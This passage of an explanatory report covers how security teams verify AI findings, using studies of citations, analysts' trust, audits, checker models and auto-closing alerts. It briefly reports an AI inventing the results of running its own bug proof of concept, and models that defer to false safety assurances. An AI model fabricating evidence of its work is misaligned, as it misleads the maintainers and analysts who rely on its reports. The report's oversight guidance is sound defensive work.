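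AI-written proofs of concept also fail more often than others. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers, the steps or programs meant to trigger a bug, compared with 5.1% of others.

Even so, the odds that a report was valid were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped to reproduce the bug. If half of the reports without such help were valid, about 69% of those with it would be. The AI's help may not have caused the difference, because people who bother to reproduce a bug may also be more careful in other ways. AI help with writing the report was not associated with higher validity. Liu and colleagues also found that reports involving AI tended to be more complete but not necessarily more valid, so completeness is not a reason to trust a report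 more.

*AnyPoC* (2026) describes a system for testing AI bug reports. It warns that the AI may invent the results of running its own proof of concept, or write one that only appears to trigger the bug. The fabricated crash in the early report to curl is an example of invented results. In this system, a separate AI agent copies the program into a fresh environment, runs it again and collects its own evidence. The agent also judges whether a real user or attacker could trigger the failure through normal operations.

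A maintainer can do the same by running the program on a clean copy of the stated version, in isolation in case the program is harmful. If a proposed fix is available, running the program again with the fix applied helps show that the program triggers the reported flaw and not another.

### Citations that nobody opens

In experiments, members of the public seldom looked at the evidence they were given. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 test in which 303 people each asked a ChatGPT-based chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations were either web pages that matched the answer or pages chosen at random from those found for other participants' questions.

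Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The evidence is weak for Ding and colleagues' conclusion that even random citations raised trust. In their analysis, matching citations added 0.39 points and random ones added about 0.13. Ratings varied so much from answer to answer that chance could easily explain an increase as small as 0.13.

Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. Even this overstates how much they checked, because a "check" meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. Among the few people who checked random citations, average trust was 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

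Checking a random citation didn't reduce participants' trust in the chatbot's later answers, perhaps because they couldn't always tell from the web address alone that the page was irrelevant. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so the extra trust in cited answers may sometimes have been justified.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, controlled whether the answers were correct. They asked 308 American adults eight two-choice factual questions each and showed them an AI's answer that was right half the time. Some answers came with three links, some with a paragraph of explanation, and some with both. The d-prime values in the table are calculated from the percentages.

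| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

D-prime is negative in the first two rows because people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether or not it was right. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, though people were still only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart.

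According to the click records, 189 of these 308 people never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. These were favourable conditions, since all the sources were real and relevant and most seemed accurate. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when an AI system cites invented or irrelevant sources.

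Contradictions helped some people notice mistakes. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. Part of that gap may come from differences between the questions, because only three had contradictory explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to highlight contradictions, since so many people miss them.

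### Screenshots in a university SOC

The security analysts in the study by Banstola and colleagues were much more demanding. The researchers spent 14 months in a large university's SOC and offered their AI companion to experienced analysts for the last four. At first, the companion reported the results of its lookups as text. The researchers say the text was correct, but the analysts wouldn't accept it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. Analysts used the companion on only three tickets in more than four weeks.

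On 28 May 2026, the companion began attaching screenshots of the pages behind its lookups. The share of the SOC's tickets that analysts ran through the companion rose from near zero in the first four weeks to 47.9% over the last four, peaking at 65.4% in one week. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the 105 tickets studied after the change.

Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts adopted the companion because they could now verify its output quickly. The analysts may also have adopted it because it saved them work. They always attached screenshots to their own reports, and with the first version they had to collect these themselves. The new version spared them that task, whether or not they examined the images closely.

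Besides adding screenshots, the researchers introduced a new report layout in mid-July that analysts had asked for, so most of the four weeks behind the 47.9% came after both changes. Analysts could also write their own instructions for the companion. On the 55 tickets where they did, the median similarity between the companion's draft and the filed report was 98%, compared with 70% on the 38 tickets that used the original instructions. Analysts who already liked the companion may have been more willing to write instructions for it. Use was also voluntary, and three tickets are too few to reliably compare drafts before and after the screenshots.

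The analysts accepted the companion's evidence more readily than its judgement. They kept text from 91% of its drafts, but only 67% of its verdicts and 69% of its recommendations. The last two figures include the 38 harmless verdicts, which the analysts never rejected and which came with no recommended action. On the other 70 tickets, they kept 34 verdicts and 36 recommendations, about half of each.

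Without an independent check, we can't tell whether the analysts rejected the right half. The study therefore shows that they adopted the companion, but not that their trust in it was well calibrated. Banstola and colleagues suggest that the analysts' edits and the errors they caught ease the concern that people trust AI too much, but the records omit any errors that nobody caught.

On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the companion's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. Many of these decisions were probably right, since tunnels are common on the campus. But later readers of the report will see a firm verdict with screenshots attached, and won't know that this evidence alone didn't settle the question. Banstola and colleagues don't report how often analysts wrote down what convinced them. A note such as "students here often run these tunnels" would let a colleague check the reason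 and see that it doesn't apply if the next tunnel is on a payroll server.

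## Deciding which findings to check and how thoroughly

A team that receives hundreds of findings a day can't check them all. A check is worth making when it is likely to save more time than it takes.

Suppose a finding has a chance *q* of being wrong, and acting on it would then cost *L* hours. An analyst who accepts it unchecked loses *qL* hours on average. A check that takes *c* hours and catches a share *d* of errors reduces that loss to *q*(1 − *d*)*L*. The check therefore pays for itself when:

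*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The same rule applies to human and AI findings, because the source affects the decision only by changing these numbers. A more reliable source has a lower *q*, and a finding with well-organised evidence has a lower *c*.

### Three cases in analyst hours

Two invented cases each involve a finding that takes 15 minutes to check. In the first, the AI reports that a laptop in the accounts department is compromised. If this is a false alarm, the laptop's user and the help desk lose four hours to isolating it. In the second, the AI judges an alert on the payroll server to be harmless. If that is wrong, an attacker may spread through the company, and cleaning up would take 2,000 hours.

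| | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Errors the check catches | Expected saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine alarm | 10% | 4 hours | 80% | 0.32 hours | Check |
| Same alarm, more reliable source | 5% | 4 hours | 80% | 0.16 hours | Accept |
| Clearing verdict on the payroll server | 0.1% | 2,000 hours | 50% | 1 hour | Check |

Checking the verdict that cleared the payroll server saves three times as much as checking the routine alarm, even though the verdict is a hundred times less likely to be wrong. An analyst with time for only one check should therefore check the payroll server.

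A team can only estimate the 2,000 hours, but it can use that estimate to work out how common errors must be for a check to save time. At that loss, a 15-minute check that catches half of the errors saves more time than it takes, on average, if more than one such verdict in 4,000 is wrong.

Ordinary alerts can fall below that line because attacks are rare. If 0.01% of alerts are attacks, an AI system that cleared every alert would be wrong only once in 10,000 times. Checking every clearance would then take more time than it saved, even if each missed attack meant a loss of 2,000 hours. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a SOC that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, where checking every clearance would take at least 6,000 hours a day. The team would have to choose the riskier clearances to check, such as those on important servers or those made after a search returned no results.

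An analyst can use the same comparison to decide when to stop checking. Suppose each 15 minutes spent on the payroll server catches half of the remaining errors. The first 15 minutes save an hour on average, the next 15 save half an hour, and the 15 after that save only as much time as they take. The analyst should then move on, because further checking would take more time than it saves.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also assumes diminishing returns in its mathematical model of a worker who hands a task to AI. The model includes the effort of redoing the work after catching an error, and the chance that the worker gets it wrong too. For the routine alarm, if working out what really happened takes an hour and the analyst gets it right 90% of the time, the expected saving falls from 0.32 hours to about 0.21, and the check is no longer worth the time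 it takes.

In this model, analysts who are neither biased nor careless can still check too little, because they spend the time while their employer bears most of the loss. If a missed attack feels to an analyst like losing 200 hours instead of 2,000, checking the payroll server seems to save only six minutes. The team should therefore set *L*, the loss from a missed attack, instead of leaving it to each analyst.

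### Where the error estimate comes from

The simplest estimate of *q* is the source's measured error rate on that type of finding. A single rate for all tasks would be misleading. Practitioners in the SANS survey were also more confident in AI on some tasks than on others.

An error rate measured on test cases needs adjusting if attacks are rarer in daily work. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to turn an AI's known error rates into a probability for each item. For a cleared alert, the calculation is:

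chance of an attack = (share of alerts that are attacks × share of attacks the AI clears) ÷ share of all alerts the AI clears

In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, the best of the five common methods cleared 40% of the attack alerts. Attacks made up 18% of that sample, so about one in 12 cleared alerts was an attack. If attacks made up 0.01% of alerts and the AI missed the same share of them, about one in 25,000 cleared alerts would be an attack.

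Within one type of finding, a confidence score can separate those that are safer to trust from those that are riskier, but raw scores are often too high or too low. To correct them, a team compares past scores with how often those findings proved right. If only 70% of findings with a score near 92% were right, the team replaces 92% with 70%. Platt scaling makes this correction with a smooth S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression uses a step function that never decreases. Neither method can separate findings that have the same score, so if a system gives every finding 92%, the corrected score for each is the system's average accuracy.

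*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes showing analysts a corrected score, a label for uncertain cases, and a recommendation based on the harm from each kind of mistake. It assumes that a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, escalating it therefore has the lower expected harm when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9%).

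They tested the proposal in a simulation on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled network traffic, using two conventional machine-learning detectors. Simulated analysts followed one of three fixed rules. The cost in the table counts 10 for each missed attack and 1 for each false alarm.

| Rule for escalating | Missed attacks (logistic regression) | Cost | Missed attacks (random forest) | Cost |
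|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of 50% or more | 23,693 | 249,889 | 27,400 | 286,034 |
| Raw score of 70% or more | 32,490 | 334,185 | 27,509 | 282,771 |
| Corrected score of 9% or more | 2,286 | 43,256 | 77 | 18,777 |

The improvement in the last row is large, but the simulation changed both the score and the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 9% would reduce missed attacks even with raw scores, so the results don't show how much the correction helped. The uncertainty label can't have contributed, because it makes the simulated analyst escalate alerts with corrected scores of 45–55%, which the analyst would already escalate at the 9% threshold.

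The ten-to-one ratio is also too low for serious intrusions. If a needless investigation takes 15 minutes, a missed attack counts as only two and a half hours of work. For the payroll server, the ratio would be 8,000 to one and the threshold about 0.01%. Chowdhury and Tanvir also tried ratios between five to one and 20 to one. They describe a follow-up study with 40 participants but leave it for future work, so we don't know whether real analysts would follow the recommendations.

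### Closing cleared cases without review

Some teams let an AI system close the cases it clears without anyone reading them. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol, and Microsoft's phishing agent worked this way at the time of the trial. Bono argues that analysts add little by reading cleared emails and that their time is better spent on alarms. His evidence is that analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the wrong clearances.

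Bono also estimated how the protocol would perform if the agent made mistakes as often as they were planted in the trial. Analysts following the protocol would find 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts working without the agent. After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the difference at four percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the groups were small, so the trial can't rule out a larger loss.

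The same data can also support an argument for review. Suppose analysts read 100 cleared emails with the verdicts visible, and five of the verdicts are wrong. At the trial's rates, they would spend about three hours, catch about three of the five, and wrongly flag about 13 harmless emails. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed phishing email does, which varies greatly between companies.

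*CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past actions and automatically closes harmless alerts, and says such systems reportedly miss few attacks. However, a system that imitates analysts can also learn their mistakes.

The main objection is that when an AI closes an alert about a real attack, nobody may ever find out. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured this risk in a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure, where the truth about every event was known. A language model removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but it also left analysts with no alert for 31–44% of the attacks.

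Canale then limited which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it was at least 90% confident. In three simulations, the complete system, using Google's Gemini 4, found 61% of attacks with about six false alarms a day. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks it was allowed to judge, but with so few attacks, its true rate of dismissing them could be as high as 11%. In three new simulations, the system found 57% of attacks and the model dismissed four.

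Much of the protection came from the fixed policy, which sent 80% of the detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's output. A team could use the checking rule to set a similar policy, letting AI close reported spam but not alerts on the payroll server. Ndichu and colleagues are more cautious. They reviewed the research and concluded that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical SOC work.

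### Auditing a random sample

A team that closes cleared cases automatically can still send a random few to analysts. For example, *APHRODITE*, a paper on intrusion detection, describes an alert classifier by Pietraszek that regularly forwarded randomly chosen alerts to an analyst instead of processing them itself.

Suppose an AI system clears 2,000 reported emails a week, and 5% of them are malicious. The team audits 2% of the cleared emails, or 40 a week, which takes about 80 minutes. The auditors shouldn't see the AI's verdict, because in Bono's trial the analysts who worked without it missed only 17% of the emails the AI had wrongly cleared. Over 13 weeks, the auditors would check 520 emails, about 26 of them malicious, and catch about 22 of those.

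The auditors would also make mistakes. Bono's control group judged 35% of correctly cleared emails to be malicious, and at that rate the auditors would wrongly flag about 13 harmless emails every week. If the team counted these as AI errors, it would put the AI's error rate at over a third instead of 5%. Someone more experienced should therefore confirm each disagreement before the team records it as an AI error.

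The audit shows how often clearances are wrong, but it stops few of the attacks. In this example, the AI wrongly clears about 100 emails a week, and the audit catches one or two. The audit can help the team find more when errors follow a pattern. If an audited email turns out to be a fake Microsoft 365 notice, the team can search all the closed cases for others like it.

Random audits work much less well for intrusions, which are so rare that 520 audited alerts would probably include none. The team still needs a sample enriched with intrusions.

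### Changing how analysts rely on AI

If audits and tests show that analysts accept too many wrong findings, one remedy is to make them think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people recruited online, who looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

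Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table combines these three designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
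| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide before they see the AI's suggestion over having them wait briefly for it.

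Deciding before seeing the AI's finding takes much longer in a SOC, because the analyst has to investigate the alert without help. This loses most of the time the AI would have saved, so it makes sense mainly for findings where a mistake would do serious damage. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using their most effective designs only where they are likely to improve the decision substantially.

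Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three versions of it failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* mentions research in which cognitive forcing may have made automation bias worse.

Answering a targeted question may take less work than making a full first judgement. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental workload. Participants thought "what if" questions were more helpful, but these worked less well, and combining both kinds didn't help further. For the laptop report, a question about assumptions might be "What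 has to be true for this log entry to belong to this laptop?"

There is less evidence about the effect of telling analysts how often the AI has been wrong. In Bono's trial, every analyst who saw the agent's verdicts also saw its accuracy figures, so the trial can't show what difference the figures made. Hearing only about mistakes could increase algorithm aversion, so feedback should include successes too, for example "38 of the 40 clearances we audited were right". An audit already provides these numbers, so reporting them takes little extra work.

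Training people to recognise common types of error has had mixed results in medicine. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained to recognise reasoning errors made fewer diagnostic errors in written cases. In another study, similar training didn't reduce medical students' errors. Both studies tested training on errors in people's own reasoning, so training analysts on an AI's mistakes could work better or worse.

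Banstola and colleagues briefed their analysts on the AI companion's limitations before the analysts used it, but had no unbriefed group for comparison. Training also goes out of date, as curl's maintainers found when the errors in AI-generated reports changed from invented functions to exaggerated severity for real bugs.

### Using a second AI as a checker

A second AI can check findings far more cheaply than an analyst, but it may accept the same claims the first one did. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how language models treat the output of static analysis, which examines code without running it. They asked models to judge pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one fixed, with notes from an analysis tool on each function. The study covered 916 pairs and 11 model configurations from four vendors.

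Some of the notes were false. A false assurance stated that the vulnerable function had a safety check that it lacked. A false alarm stated that a check in the repaired function was missing or didn't protect the code. Liu and Gao compared the results with those for true notes about the same lines of code.

False assurances did more harm than false alarms. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. For two other models, the share fell by 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check that was reported missing and found it.

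In ordinary audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances, though it could usually spot a false assurance when asked to. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances. Similarly, the analysts in Bono's trial deferred to the AI much more when it cleared an email than when it flagged one.

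Changing the instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised the share of vulnerable functions found from 64% to 82% in the first test. On new code, it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. A separate verification step worked better. In one request, the model checked each note against the code, and in a second, it judged the function with the refuted notes marked. On another set of new code, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For another model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. The extra step doubles the number of requests.

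Checkers also add less than expected when they make the same mistakes as the system they check. Suppose two AI systems each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes were unrelated, 1% of attacks would get past both. But if the second misses 60% of the attacks that the first missed, 6% get past both. In the checking rule, *d* is the share of the first system's errors that the second catches, so *d* is 40% here, even though the second system catches 90% of attacks overall.

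The five methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested show this overlap. All of them used the same model, and each missed between 40% and 70% of the 225 attack alerts. All five missed the same 26 alerts, compared with the roughly nine expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. Combining the methods would still have helped, since together they caught 88% of the attack alerts, while the best method alone caught 60%. But escalating every alert that any method flagged would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts.

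*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that a model checking its own work can't detect the errors it makes consistently. A different model may help more. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), verifying answers with a larger model was generally more cost-effective than verifying them with the original model, which brought only marginal gains. On medical questions, however, the larger model's checks showed no clear benefit relative to their cost.

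The model that produced a finding can also be useful for checking it if it reviews the case afresh. In AIDA, the three-agent system by Tsegai and colleagues, the challenger receives the evidence but not the private reasoning behind the verdict, and the judge can request more evidence. The judge corrected 31 wrong verdicts and overturned no correct ones. But if the evidence is wrong, say because a log entry belongs to a different laptop, every agent that reads it may make the same mistake. A colleague who reads only the AI's report may make it too, so a good check should include a record that the original finding didn't rely on.

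### When to measure again

An error rate applies only to the system and alerts the team measured it on, so the team should measure again when the vendor changes the model, anyone changes the instructions, or new kinds of alerts arrive.

Further training can make a model worse at sorting alerts. Canale took a small language model that had learned from labelled examples to sort alerts and trained it further by rewarding correct answers. Before the further training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types it hadn't seen in training. That share rose in all six training runs, to 43–86%.

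New types of attack can cause an even larger drop. Canale's complete system found about 60% of attacks in the main simulations, but only 17% of attacks whose types hadn't been used to tune it. A team that adds a new cloud service or log source shouldn't assume its old error rates still apply.

A single test can give a misleading result even if the system hasn't changed. In Liu and Gao's study, false assurances hardly affected the model qwen-plus on the first set of code, but its detection rate fell by 11 percentage points on another set.

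A team can make repeated testing easier by keeping a set of past cases with known answers and running the AI on them before each change takes effect. It should add recent cases regularly and hide the answers from anyone who writes the AI's instructions, so that they can't tune the system to the test. The team can also run the old and new versions side by side on live alerts and review the cases where they disagree. This quickly shows which version is better, but it misses errors that both versions make.

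After a change, the team should also recalculate its correction for confidence scores, because findings that a new model scores at 92% may be correct more or less often than before. It should audit more cleared cases for the first few weeks, while people are still learning how the new version fails. Vendors may update a model without telling their customers, so the team should also run its test set on a regular schedule.
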